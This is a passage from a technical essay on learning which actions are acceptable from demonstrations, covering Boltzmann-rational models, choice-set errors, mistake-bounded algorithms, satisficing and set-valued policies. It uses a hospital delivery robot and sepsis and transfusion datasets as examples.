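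If the reward is entirely unknown, a wrong β does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that it only multiplies all the rewards by a constant, which preserves their order. It does harm when a prior or a known task reward has already fixed the scale. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several values of β in small grid worlds, with demonstrators who ranged from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it, especially with few demonstrations. One likely reason is that a high β implies that slips are rare, so the program treats a slip as a real preference.

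A single β for all the data may also be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between human judgements, so that those affected by a known bias count for less. The paper deals with comparisons between chatbot responses, but the same method could extend to demonstrations. A choice carries no information at β = 0, so if someone recorded which trips the worker made out of habit, an engineer could set β close to 0 for those trips.

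### When people are wrong in a regular way

The model has the advantage of allowing for mistakes with only one parameter. It also turns small differences in frequency into estimates of how much worse one action is than another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning a task and proves general limits on the error in the inferred reward if they are Boltzmann-rational. The weaker assumption that their average loss shrinks towards zero as they learn offers no such guarantee, because these people may reveal nothing about how the inferior actions compare. But the paper also notes the irony that a person would have to estimate every value perfectly to make mistakes in exactly the Boltzmann proportions.

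Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when people err in other ways. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. They started from the standard equation for the value of an action, which adds its immediate reward to the value of whatever follows, and changed one part at a time. Some of the simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some overrated their chances of a good outcome, and others overestimated their control over random events. The researchers then measured how much probability a Bayesian program gave to the true reward among 64 candidates, in 20 small random worlds.

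When the program wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann program infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more than the small one. But the person never rejected the larger reward, just as a worker who has never heard of route B has not rejected it.

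In many cases, the program did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another helped. The hospital may therefore need to know only that a worker acts from habit, not how strong the habit is.

Chan and colleagues also found that imperfect people can be more informative than perfect ones if the program models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. Out of a possible 1.386 units of information, the program gained 0.696 from the three-step driver and 0.004 from the seven-step driver. So not overtaking revealed something about the three-step driver's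 preferences but almost nothing about the seven-step driver's. Choices with Boltzmann noise are also more informative than perfect choices, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses.

*Supervised Reward Inference* cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's reward and biases generally cannot be learned together from the same demonstrations without further assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out that the person is trying to get the worst possible result. *Supervised Reward Inference* therefore proposes to learn the link between behaviour and reward from data. The difficulty then is finding examples in which the true reward is already known.

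### What else could the person have done?

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over the person's choice set, meaning all the actions they could have taken. The engineer usually has to guess this set. In the peanut example, the robot's guess included a packet that the shopper never saw. Freedman and colleagues compared several kinds of wrong guess in simulation. They measured loss as how much less true reward a robot earned on average than one that knew the right set, so a negative loss means it earned more.

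| The robot's guess | Best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Open to the person | 0.04 |
| Too large | Open to the person | −0.04 |
| Too large | Closed to the person | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping the true set | Open to the person | −0.001 |
| Partly overlapping the true set | Closed to the person | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so most wrong guesses did not change the robot's behaviour, but a few did great harm. In the worst example, the person could choose only between two long paths through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot compared that path only with shorter paths that had less lava, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long walks, when the person disliked both. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set, which makes such extreme cases less likely.

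In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite. They consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but lacks the skill, and always spills some. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup level will infer that they wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational demonstrator, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates the set will at worst learn nothing.

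It is impractical to wait for a person to reveal their full choice set, because people who are trying to do well rarely show their worst options. If a person with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, the probability of seeing it turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey's program instead generates alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler to perform, such as the same movement with random errors or with fewer joystick commands. In a test where ten students taught a robot arm three tasks, it estimated the intended rewards more accurately than a program that assumed the students could have demonstrated anything. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately made the tasks too hard to demonstrate properly, so it shows an advantage only when the teacher's ability limits the demonstration.

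The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Adding worse alternatives to the choice set makes the demonstrated action look sensible, while adding better ones that the person did not have makes it look like a poor choice. Freedman and colleagues' large sets help mainly when they bring in worse options, and the clumsy movements that Jonnavittula and Losey's program generates are mostly worse too. An engineer can therefore add worse options freely, but should have evidence that the person could have taken a better option before adding it.

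A monitor loses evidence about any action left out of the choice set. If the engineer removes B because the worker may not know about it, the ten trips no longer count against B, and the program has only its prior to go on. Removing D for the same reason would discard useful evidence. With D in the set at its known reward of 1.5, the model predicts that the worker will take it on 49 per cent of trips, so the chance of ten trips without it is about 0.1 per cent. Something must have kept the worker out of intensive care, and constraint inference accounts for this by adding forbidden actions to the model.

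## Can the acceptable actions be learned from one correct example at a time?

Strong sampling and the Boltzmann-rational model both specify how a demonstrator chooses among acceptable actions, and both lead to wrong conclusions about a worker who acts from habit. Joshi and colleagues prove that a program can learn to answer well without any assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. However, a program that answers well has not necessarily learned which departures are acceptable.

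The program receives training questions, each with one correct answer from the demonstrator, and must then answer new questions from the same source almost as accurately as the demonstrator. An unknown standard determines which answers are correct, and any correct answer counts. In the hospital, a question is a delivery and an answer is a route.

### A simple demonstrator or a simple standard?

A program can answer new questions only if something connects them to the old ones. Engineers often make this connection by assuming that the demonstrator is simple, meaning that the demonstrator's policy is on a short list of candidates. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the standard of correctness is on a short list. In mathematics homework, a simple demonstrator would be a student whose written solutions an engineer could model down to the choice of words, while a simple standard would be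 a marking scheme that could stay short even if students wrote very differently.

If the demonstrator is always correct, it is safer to assume that the standard is simple than that the demonstrator's policy is simple. An engineer with a list of candidate policies can turn each one into a standard that accepts exactly the answers the policy sometimes gives, so the list of standards is no longer than the list of policies. A program that satisfies the standard made from the demonstrator's own policy will give only answers the demonstrator might have given, all of which are correct. Converting standards into policies can make the list much longer. If a standard accepts three answers to each of ten questions, a policy could choose evenly within any nonempty subset of the correct answers to each question. That gives seven possibilities per question and about 282 million policies in total, even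 without counting policies that choose unevenly.

In an extreme case, the standard accepts every answer. The program then needs no training, yet it cannot learn to copy the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator has fixed the answers to 2,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each. A thousand demonstrations cover at most half of them, and the program can only guess how the demonstrator would answer the rest. It will depart from the demonstrator on about half of those, and every departure will be harmless.

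### Why maximum likelihood fails

Maximum likelihood selects the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Developers use it to train language models on example answers. It works well if the demonstrator's policy is on a short list of candidates, but Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail completely if there is a short list only for the standard that determines which actions are acceptable.

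Their first example has two candidate standards, a strict one that accepts only the answer 0 and a lenient one that accepts both 0 and 1. The strict standard is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. The program considers every policy whose answers are all acceptable under at least one of the standards.

The likelihood depends only on the training questions, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when a policy answers 0 to all of them. The policy that always answers 0 does this, but so does a policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others, which the lenient standard allows. Both have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood may return the second. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and 100 demonstrations, that policy is right at most 1 per cent of the time. More demonstrations do not solve the problem in general, because the pool of questions could always be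 much larger.

The theorem shows only that maximum likelihood may return a bad policy. An obvious fix is to consider just one policy per standard, the one that picks with equal probability among all the answers the standard accepts, as under strong sampling. The lenient standard would then give each 0 a probability of one half, and maximum likelihood would soon select the strict standard.

This repair fails in a second example, where one question has 200 possible answers. The narrow standard accepts a popular answer and 99 others. The broad standard, which is the true one, accepts the popular answer and 100 answers that the narrow one rejects. The demonstrator always gives the popular answer. Each demonstration has a probability of 1/100 under the narrow standard and 1/101 under the broad one, so 1,000 demonstrations are about 21,000 times as likely under the narrow standard. The program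 therefore adopts the narrow standard, picks evenly among its 100 answers, and is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Further demonstrations increase the ratio in favour of the narrow standard. A program that repeated the popular answer would always be right, because both standards accept it.

### The doubling algorithm

A program can avoid both failures by looking for answers that many standards accept. In the simplest version, a majority vote, the program discards every standard that rejects a demonstration, then gives the answer accepted by the largest number of remaining standards. If some answer satisfies all of them, the program cannot be wrong. If none does, the demonstrator's next answer will rule out at least one more standard. With |R| candidate standards, the program makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes. This guarantee is poor when the list is long, and Joshi and colleagues show that the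 number of mistakes can indeed grow in proportion to the list's length.

Their better algorithm gives each standard a weight:

1. Start every standard with a weight of 1.
2. For each possible answer to the current question, add up the weights of the standards that accept it. Give the answer with the largest total.
3. Observe the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every standard that rejects it to 0.
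4. Double the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the program's own. Leave the weight unchanged if the standard accepts both.

Nobody tells the program whether its own answer was correct.

A hypothetical robot delivers to three wards and can reach each by an east or a west corridor. It has ten candidate rule books. Rule book 1 always permits the east corridor and never the west. The other nine always permit the west corridor and forbid the east corridor for only one ward, which is the first ward in rule books 2 to 4, the second in 5 to 7, and the third in 8 to 10. Books that agree about these three wards differ about others. The worker takes the east corridor every time.

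| Ward | Weight for east | Weight for west | Robot takes | Worker takes | Weight of rule book 1 afterwards | Total weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 9 | west | east | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | west | east | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | east | east | 4 | 4 |

On the first delivery, nine rule books permit the west corridor and seven permit the east, so the robot goes west. The worker goes east, which eliminates rule books 2 to 4. Rule book 1 permits the worker's route but not the robot's, so its weight doubles. The other six permit both routes and keep a weight of 1. The same thing happens on the second delivery, which leaves rule book 1 and three others. On the third, rule book 1 outweighs those three by 4 to 3, so the robot goes east.

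A majority vote would have sent the robot west on all three deliveries. The difference grows as the list gets longer. With 1,000 wards and 3,001 rule books in the same pattern, a majority vote makes 1,000 mistakes if rule book 1 is true, while the doubling algorithm still makes two.

The proof that mistakes are always rare relies on the fact that the total weight never increases. Let a be the weight of the standards that accept only the demonstrator's answer, b the weight of those that accept only the program's answer, and c the weight of those that accept both. The program gave the answer with the largest total, so b + c is at least a + c, which means b is at least a. Doubling adds a to the total, and elimination removes at least b. On the first delivery, for example, a is 1, b is 3 and c is 6, so the total falls from 10 to 8.

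The true standard accepts every demonstration, so the program never eliminates it. Its weight doubles each time the program makes a mistake and is 2^M after M mistakes. One standard's weight cannot exceed the total, which started at |R|. So 2^M ≤ |R|, and

M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a list of a million standards, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions there are or how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

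### What the program concludes from a departure

The robot departed from the worker on its first two deliveries. Both departures were errors if rule book 1 is true, but harmless if rule book 8 is true. The algorithm makes the same adjustment in either case, because it never determines whether a departure was wrong. It moves weight towards the rule books under which the departure would have been wrong, so that the next answer is more likely to satisfy them.

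The weights are therefore not probabilities. After the second delivery, rule book 1 has four sevenths of the total weight, but three of the four remaining rule books permit both of the robot's trips. If the ten rule books were equally probable at the start and the worker goes east out of habit whenever that is allowed, the probability that the robot broke a rule is only one in four. A monitor that flagged any action forbidden by rule books with more than half of the total weight would still flag the west corridor.

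The program can also perform perfectly without learning the acceptable set. In the example with the strict and lenient standards, both accept 0, so the doubling algorithm answers 0 from the start. It makes no mistakes and its weights never change, but it never learns whether 1 is acceptable. That may be enough for an engineer who wants a robot that behaves acceptably, but not for one who wants to judge another agent's departures.

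### Imperfect demonstrators and second answers

The doubling algorithm relies on a demonstrator who is always correct. One wrong demonstration is enough to eliminate the true standard for good. For imperfect demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues use gentler adjustments, with a step size γ between 0 and 1. If scores are 0 or 1, the program multiplies a standard's weight by 1 + γ when the standard rejects the program's answer, and by 1 − γ when it rejects the demonstrator's. No standard ever reaches zero. The number of mistakes by the program is then at most

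(1 + 2γ) × (the demonstrator's mistakes) + log₂|R| / γ.

Suppose there are 1,024 standards and the demonstrator gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. With γ = 0.3, the program gets at most 113 wrong.

Improving accuracy can also take many more demonstrations when the demonstrator is sometimes wrong. If the demonstrator is always correct, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy grows as 1/ε, so a margin one tenth the size takes ten times as many. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the number can grow as 1/ε², so the same improvement can take a hundred times as many. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no program can avoid the 1/ε² growth if it gives one answer per question, but that the rate returns to 1/ε if the program may give two answers and the better one counts.

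They explain the difference with a question that has two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52 per cent of the time when ε = 0.01. A program that guesses is right 50 per cent of the time, which is not close enough to the demonstrator's rate, so it has to work out which answer the demonstrator favours. After 2,500 demonstrations, the expected lead over an even split is only two standard errors. With ε = 0.001, the same lead in standard errors takes 250,000 demonstrations. But a program that returns both a and b is certain to include the correct answer without any demonstrations.

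The general algorithm chooses a set of answers that covers as much weight as possible. With two answers and scores of 0 or 1, it multiplies a standard's weight by 1.5 if the standard accepts the demonstrator's answer but neither of the program's, and by 0.75 if it accepts at least one of the program's answers but not the demonstrator's. Two answers also help when the demonstrator is always correct, though less. Joshi and colleagues show that in that case, with a list of 1,024 standards, the program makes at most six mistakes instead of ten, counting a mistake only when both answers are wrong.

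The second answer is useful only if someone or something can tell which is better. A writer can choose between two suggested sentences, and a computer can test two programs. A delivery robot cannot take two routes at once, so a person would have to choose, and the choice would add information that the demonstrations lack. Chakraborty and Ma do not analyse what happens if the choice is sometimes wrong.

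### How much does a demonstration leave out?

A demonstration shows one acceptable action, but there may be others. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback. In the first, the program sees one correct answer after each question. In the second, it is also told whether its own answer was correct. In the third, it sees every correct answer, a setting that Raman, Subedi and Tewari had studied in *Online Learning with Set-Valued Feedback* (2023).

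For each arrangement, Pour and colleagues find the exact number of mistakes that the best deterministic program makes in the worst case, even when the list of standards is infinite. When the list R is finite and includes the true standard, more feedback can reduce this number, but the best program makes at most log₂|R| mistakes even with demonstrations alone. With any of the three kinds of feedback, a program can avoid all mistakes only if every question has an answer that all the candidate standards accept.

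The comparison changes if no standard on the list is exactly right. Suppose a single question recurs, with possible answers 1, 2 and 3, and the three candidate standards accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. On two thirds of occasions both 2 and 3 are correct, and on the other third only 1 is. The demonstrator chooses 2 and 3 equally often when both are correct, so each of the three answers appears a third of the time.

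A program that always answers 2 is wrong a third of the time, and one that always answers 1 is wrong two thirds of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3 were the worst answer instead, so the program has no way to identify which answer to avoid. The best it can do is choose among all three at random, which makes it wrong four ninths of the time. The best candidate standard, {2, 3}, misdescribes the correct answers a third of the time. The gap of one ninth between these two error rates does not shrink with more demonstrations.

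| What the program sees after each answer | Extra mistakes over T questions, compared with the best standard |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | at least T/9 |
| One correct answer, and whether its own was right | grows no faster than about √T |
| All the correct answers | at most log₂3, or about 1.6 |

Over 9,000 questions, demonstrations alone can therefore cost 1,000 extra mistakes that a full list of correct answers would almost entirely prevent.

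Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, explain why demonstrations eliminate little when each candidate is a policy that gives one answer. Suppose one policy always takes route A and another always takes route B. A demonstration of A does not count against the policy that takes B, because both routes may be acceptable. It shows only that B is not the sole acceptable route. Their program therefore tracks sets of policies, and eliminates a set when none of its members would have given the demonstrator's answer. This works if the acceptable answers are always exactly those that some fixed set of policies would give. Without that condition, they show that mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with only two policies.

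### An action whose absence reveals nothing

The bound of log₂|R| is useless if the list of standards is infinite. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) work out which infinite lists a program can learn from. They assume that no question has more than ℓ correct answers and that the true standard is on the list.

If the number of possible answers is finite, a program can learn from yes-or-no feedback on its own proposals whenever it can learn from complete sets of correct answers. Demonstrations are sometimes not enough, because several standards may accept the same answer. If the demonstrator gives only answers that all of them accept, the program cannot tell the standards apart, so it must find answers that are right under every one. Hanneke and colleagues therefore study intersections, the answers that a group of standards has in common.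 They prove that a program can learn from demonstrations exactly when it could learn the intersections of at most ℓ + 1 standards from complete sets.

Groups of more than ℓ + 1 standards add no new conflicts. Suppose several standards have no answer in common on some question. Any one of them accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers there must be another standard that rejects it. So that standard and at most ℓ others already have no answer in common.

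Their example of a list that defeats demonstrations has three possible answers, and it translates easily to a hospital. A robot can reach each ward by a corridor, by the north lift or by the south lift. There are two possibilities:

- The corridor is open for every ward, along with exactly one of the lifts. Which lift it is varies from ward to ward without any pattern.
- The corridor is closed for every ward, and both lifts are always open.

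The demonstrator never takes the corridor. For each ward they take an open lift, and the record of lifts looks the same in both cases, so we can learn nothing about the corridor from it.

Hanneke and colleagues calculate how often this makes the robot choose wrongly. Suppose the corridor is closed with probability 1/3 and open with probability 2/3. On a delivery to a ward that is not in the record, the corridor is wrong with probability 1/3. Each lift is also wrong with probability 1/3, because there is a 2/3 chance that only one lift is open and then a 1/2 chance that it is the other one. So the robot will be wrong a third of the time on new wards, whichever route it takes. A longer record helps only with the wards it contains, and the hospital can always have wards that are not in it.

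The robot could avoid all further mistakes by asking someone whether the corridor is acceptable. If it is, the robot can take the corridor everywhere, and if not, it can take either lift everywhere. This worker never takes the corridor, and no number of their demonstrations will show whether it is acceptable.

This is consistent with the bound for the doubling algorithm. With n wards, there are 2^n ways to assign the open lifts, plus the case in which the corridor is closed, so the bound is about n mistakes, or one per ward.

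### How many demonstrations are enough?

Even when demonstrations are sufficient in principle, the program may need very many. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of possible answers and up to ℓ correct ones per question, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε grows no faster than about ε^(−ℓ), and that for some lists it grows that fast. The number of complete sets of correct answers needed grows only as about 1/ε. If ℓ is 3, cutting the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent can take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many complete sets.

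The lists that require so many demonstrations have rare, hidden exceptions. In an example with ℓ = 3, the situations form a grid of 100 by 100 by 100, and each has the same three possible answers. Every answer has one hidden slice of the grid, containing a hundredth of the situations, in which it is unacceptable unless it is the demonstrator's answer. The demonstrator answers 1 or 2 in each situation according to a coin toss made in advance, so the demonstrations don't reveal where the slices are. In any situation missing from the record, each answer has at least a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. The program can do better only in situations where it has seen a demonstration, and the grid contains a million situations.

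This is a worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues note that some lists equally complex by their measure need only about 1/ε demonstrations. Their bound also helps little with open-ended text, where a question may have millions of correct answers and ℓ is enormous. The bound for a finite list of standards is better there because it does not depend on how many answers are correct. An engineer with a short list of plausible standards therefore gains much more than one who knows only that the acceptable sets are small.

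### Long tasks and large classes

These theorems treat each answer as a single choice, but most robots make many choices in a row. Joshi and colleagues note that a whole sequence of actions can count as one answer if every action has a fixed result. With four options at each of 20 junctions, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. The bound on mistakes does not depend on this number, but the program still has to find the sequence with the most weight. When a sequence is rejected, the program also doesn't learn which step was wrong.

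Treating a sequence as one answer no longer works when chance affects what happens next, for example if a bed might be blocking the corridor. An older algorithm, which Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007, allows for chance, but the program has to know the probabilities in advance.

The size of the list is a harder problem. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^32,000,000 different standards, so the bound on mistakes is 32 million. With a fixed set of training data, the corresponding guarantee for a 1 per cent error rate requires more than 50 billion demonstrations. Computation is a bigger obstacle still, because a direct implementation stores a separate weight for every standard. Joshi and colleagues hope that approximations will work in practice, but they leave this open. Chakraborty and Ma's algorithm has a similar limitation, because it must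 identify exactly which answers have the most weight.

The theorems also count every mistake equally. With 1,024 candidate rule books, the doubling algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, but all ten could be trips through intensive care. The algorithm also can't identify its last mistake, because it gets no report when it makes one. A hospital could accept ten late deliveries while a robot learns, but it would need to prevent even the first trip along a forbidden route.

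## What changes if the demonstrator aims for good enough?

A worker who always takes route A may have stopped looking once they found a route that worked. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon doubted that people choose like the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts and can calculate which option is best. He proposed instead that people have an aspiration level, which he defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted by Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper). He called choosing an option that meets this level satisficing.

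*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses the aspiration level as a threshold x₀:

u(x) = 1 if x > x₀, and 0 if x ≤ x₀.

If a house seller's threshold is $15,000, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. The seller would still prefer the larger offer if both arrived together, so the model fits best when options arrive one at a time.

If the hospital worker's threshold is 0.85, routes A, B and C all meet it, so ten trips along A show only that A is good enough. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the same trips are evidence that A is better than B, even when the model is derived by assuming that the person settles for less than the best.

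Knowing the search order can restore some information. A worker who tries routes one at a time and keeps the first acceptable one has rejected every route they tried before A and has not judged the rest. If B starts right outside the pharmacy, so the worker must have tried it first, the trips by A are strong evidence against B. If the order was random, choosing A is a single draw from the acceptable routes, which is only weak evidence against the others. Further trips add no evidence, because the worker has no reason to search again.

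### Judging results instead of resemblance

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) build an imitation method on this idea in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. Their agent tries to perform so well that the demonstrator would accept the result whatever the demonstrator's aspirations are. It does this without learning those aspirations.

The method compares trajectories (records of whole runs) using cost features, quantities that should be low, such as a simulated spacecraft's distance from its landing pad. An aspiration consists of weights w that combine the features into one cost, a threshold ν, and the start and end of the part of the run it covers. A trajectory meets the aspiration if its cost over that part is below ν. A trajectory is acceptable if it meets every aspiration in the demonstrator's aspiration set. The set can differ between demonstrations, for instance because the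 demonstrator is tired or has become more skilled.

Suppose the demonstrator finds their own run acceptable. If the agent's run costs no more on any feature, its combined cost is no higher under any non-negative weights, so it also falls below every threshold that the demonstration met. Subdominance measures how far the agent is from this position. For feature k it is

[ α_k × ( f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃) ) + 1 ]₊

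where f_k(ξ) is the agent's cost, f_k(ξ̃) is the demonstrator's, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is a hinge: it stays at zero as long as the agent wins by at least 1/α_k, then rises in a straight line. The method adds up the features and averages over the demonstrations.

Suppose the worker steered the robot slowly along A, taking 10 minutes and jolting the medicines four times. With α = 0.5 for minutes and α = 1 for jolts, the agent must finish at least two minutes faster and with at least one fewer jolt.

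| Agent's run | Minutes | Jolts | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the worker's run on A | 10 | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B, at the robot's own pace | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C, at the robot's own pace | 11 | 2 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| D, through intensive care | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The departure along B scores better than an exact copy. C is slower but smoother, and a worker who cares mainly about jolts would accept it. A positive score therefore does not show that a run is unacceptable. A monitor that flagged every positive score would flag even the exact copy.

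Shah and colleagues prove that zero subdominance guarantees acceptance, yet D scores zero. The theorem assumes that the cost features cover everything the demonstrator cares about, and this list leaves out intensive care. It also assumes that less of each cost is never worse. Speed violates this assumption if the hospital wants the robot to move at walking pace, but the engineer can instead use the difference from walking pace as the cost. The theorem also covers only aspirations about whole runs. A quick and smooth delivery can include one corner taken recklessly, so Shah and colleagues also offer a version that compares parts of runs.

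If "metres travelled in intensive care" is added to the costs, subdominance can never reach zero. The worker's figure is 0, and no agent can go below that, so this feature contributes at least 1 to every score. For a rule that the demonstrator keeps perfectly, the engineer should drop the margin and require only that the agent's cost be no higher than the demonstrator's, a test that B passes and D fails.

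The margin helps the results carry over to new demonstrations. Training ignores any demonstration that the agent already beats by the margin on every cost, so poor demonstrations lose their influence. Under some conditions on the features, the average rate of guaranteed acceptance is at least 1 minus the fraction of demonstrations that still influence training. If 12 of 100 do, that rate is at least 88 per cent.

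### How acceptable were the results?

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a mediocre program. They divided how often the agent's run was guaranteed to satisfy a demonstrator by how often one demonstration would satisfy the demonstrator of another. The table compares their main version with behavioural cloning and with GAIL, which trains an agent until a classifier cannot distinguish it from the demonstrator. The last two columns give the average true reward.

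| Task | Acceptability, cloning | Acceptability, GAIL | Acceptability, subdominance | Reward, demonstrations | Reward, subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.19 | 2.24 | 2.64 | 116 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 113 | 268 |
| Hopper | 0.00 | 6.40 | 1.63 | 858 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.00 | 3.99 | 1.93 | 686 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 8.73 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 891 | 1,688 |

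The subdominance method was the only one of the three to score above 1 on every task. But each score is relative to how often one demonstration satisfied another, so if that happened 10 per cent of the time, a score of 1.03 would mean only 10.3 per cent.

Acceptability and reward can also diverge. T-REX, which infers a reward from ranked demonstrations and maximises it, kept the pole upright almost perfectly but had an acceptability of 0.04, because the cart moved far more than in the demonstrations. When Shah and colleagues' method learned its own cost features on the lunar lander, its acceptability by the original features rose to 2.24. However, its average reward was −269, worse than the worst demonstration at −196, so low costs on the original features evidently do not guarantee a good landing.

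When people gave demonstrations with a game controller, the main version scored 193 and the players scored 173. Every rival method had a negative average. The versions that compared parts of runs scored only 6 and −76. The researchers calculated acceptability from the costs and did not ask demonstrators what they would accept.

### Keeping every action close to the best

A set-valued policy returns a set of actions for each situation. Tang and colleagues keep actions whose value is within a margin ζ of the best, but many small losses can add up. Suppose a robot goes through 20 junctions, and a slow turn at any of them cuts its chance of arriving on time by 2 per cent. If ζ is 0.05 and the engineer values each turn by assuming perfect choices afterwards, every slow turn is within the margin. A robot that makes all 20 slow turns keeps only 0.98^20, or 67 per cent, of its original chance.

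Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst permitted choice at every later step:

1. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate the best attainable value in each situation.
2. After each action, list the actions in the next situation whose estimated value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best.
3. Update the estimate for the action just taken, using its reward plus the value of the worst action on the list. If the list is empty, use the best action.

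At the junctions, this permits slow turns only at the last two, because a third would lower the chance to 94 per cent. A slow turn at the first junction does no more damage than one at the last, so an action can fall outside the set because the algorithm has used up the margin elsewhere. The guarantee holds only if the agent never returns to an earlier situation and no reward is negative. In other simulations, the sets sometimes kept changing when ζ was large.

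Tang and colleagues applied the algorithm to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. With ζ at 0.05, half of the situations had more than one acceptable action, and these were often similar doses. But the algorithm also rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. The researchers suggest that some patients were so ill that the outcome was similar either way. The reward did not include side effects or the patient's wishes, which could make the two options very different.

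A margin of 5 per cent is also larger than it sounds. If we ignore the small discount on later rewards, a value of 90 means a 95 per cent chance of survival, and a value 5 per cent lower means 92.75 per cent, or about two more deaths per 100 patients. At a value of 20, the same margin lowers the chance of survival by only half a percentage point. The researchers found more near-equivalent actions for healthier patients and suggested that the choice of treatment matters less for them, but the margin is also wider in absolute terms for these patients, which may explain part of the difference.

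The algorithm considered only doses that clinicians had given at least five times in a similar situation. It therefore excluded rare doses for lack of data, whether or not they were harmful. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) handles this better by putting unobserved doses in a separate category. It rejects only doses that are significantly worse than the program's recommendation, yet it judged 69.9 per cent of clinicians' observed actions suboptimal. Either most treatment decisions were poor or the model did not account for some of the clinicians' reasons. The rule also sets no minimum size for a loss, so with enough data even a negligible one becomes statistically significant.

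Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, likewise exclude a treatment only if the evidence shows that it is worse. They calculate a range of plausible outcomes for each treatment, find the highest lower limit, and keep every treatment whose upper limit reaches it. Suppose the ranges for three treatments are 70 to 80, 60 to 75 and 40 to 65. The highest lower limit is 70, so they keep the first two and exclude the third. They would also keep a little-used fourth treatment with a range of 10 to 95, because the evidence doesn't show that it is worse. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the remaining treatments include at least one of the best, but not that all of them are good.

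In a simulation, two of four treatments were equally good for half of the patients. One version of the method returned exactly those two for 81 per cent of these patients. Another version, with wider ranges, did so for 31 per cent and kept an average of 2.64 treatments across all patients. The researchers also used 32,480 accident records to decide who should receive a massive blood transfusion. Their preferred version allowed either giving or withholding the transfusion for 15 per cent of new patients, and estimated survival under it was close to that achieved by clinicians.

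A second method from the same paper, applied to 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, has a setting that controls how many hormone doses stay in the set. Tightening it removed the high doses first and left the middle ones. The outcome being maximised was the number of follicles, which leaves out the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. A clinician can account for that risk by choosing the lowest dose in the set.

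### Where should the threshold be?

Ten trips by route A are consistent with any aspiration level below 1, so the demonstrations do not determine the level and the engineer has to set it. Raising it does not keep the robot out of intensive care, because route D, which goes through intensive care, has the highest task reward and is the last route to fall short of the level.

An upper limit on the expected total can help. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected total within an interval. An interval from 0.85 to 1.1 would rule out taking D every time, but it would still allow the robot to take D on a third of its trips and C on the others, which averages exactly 1.1. The limit would also stop the robot from always using a new corridor that really was better. The paper's agents can pursue several criteria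 at once, so the hospital could add a separate limit on time in intensive care, but only if someone recognizes the need for it.

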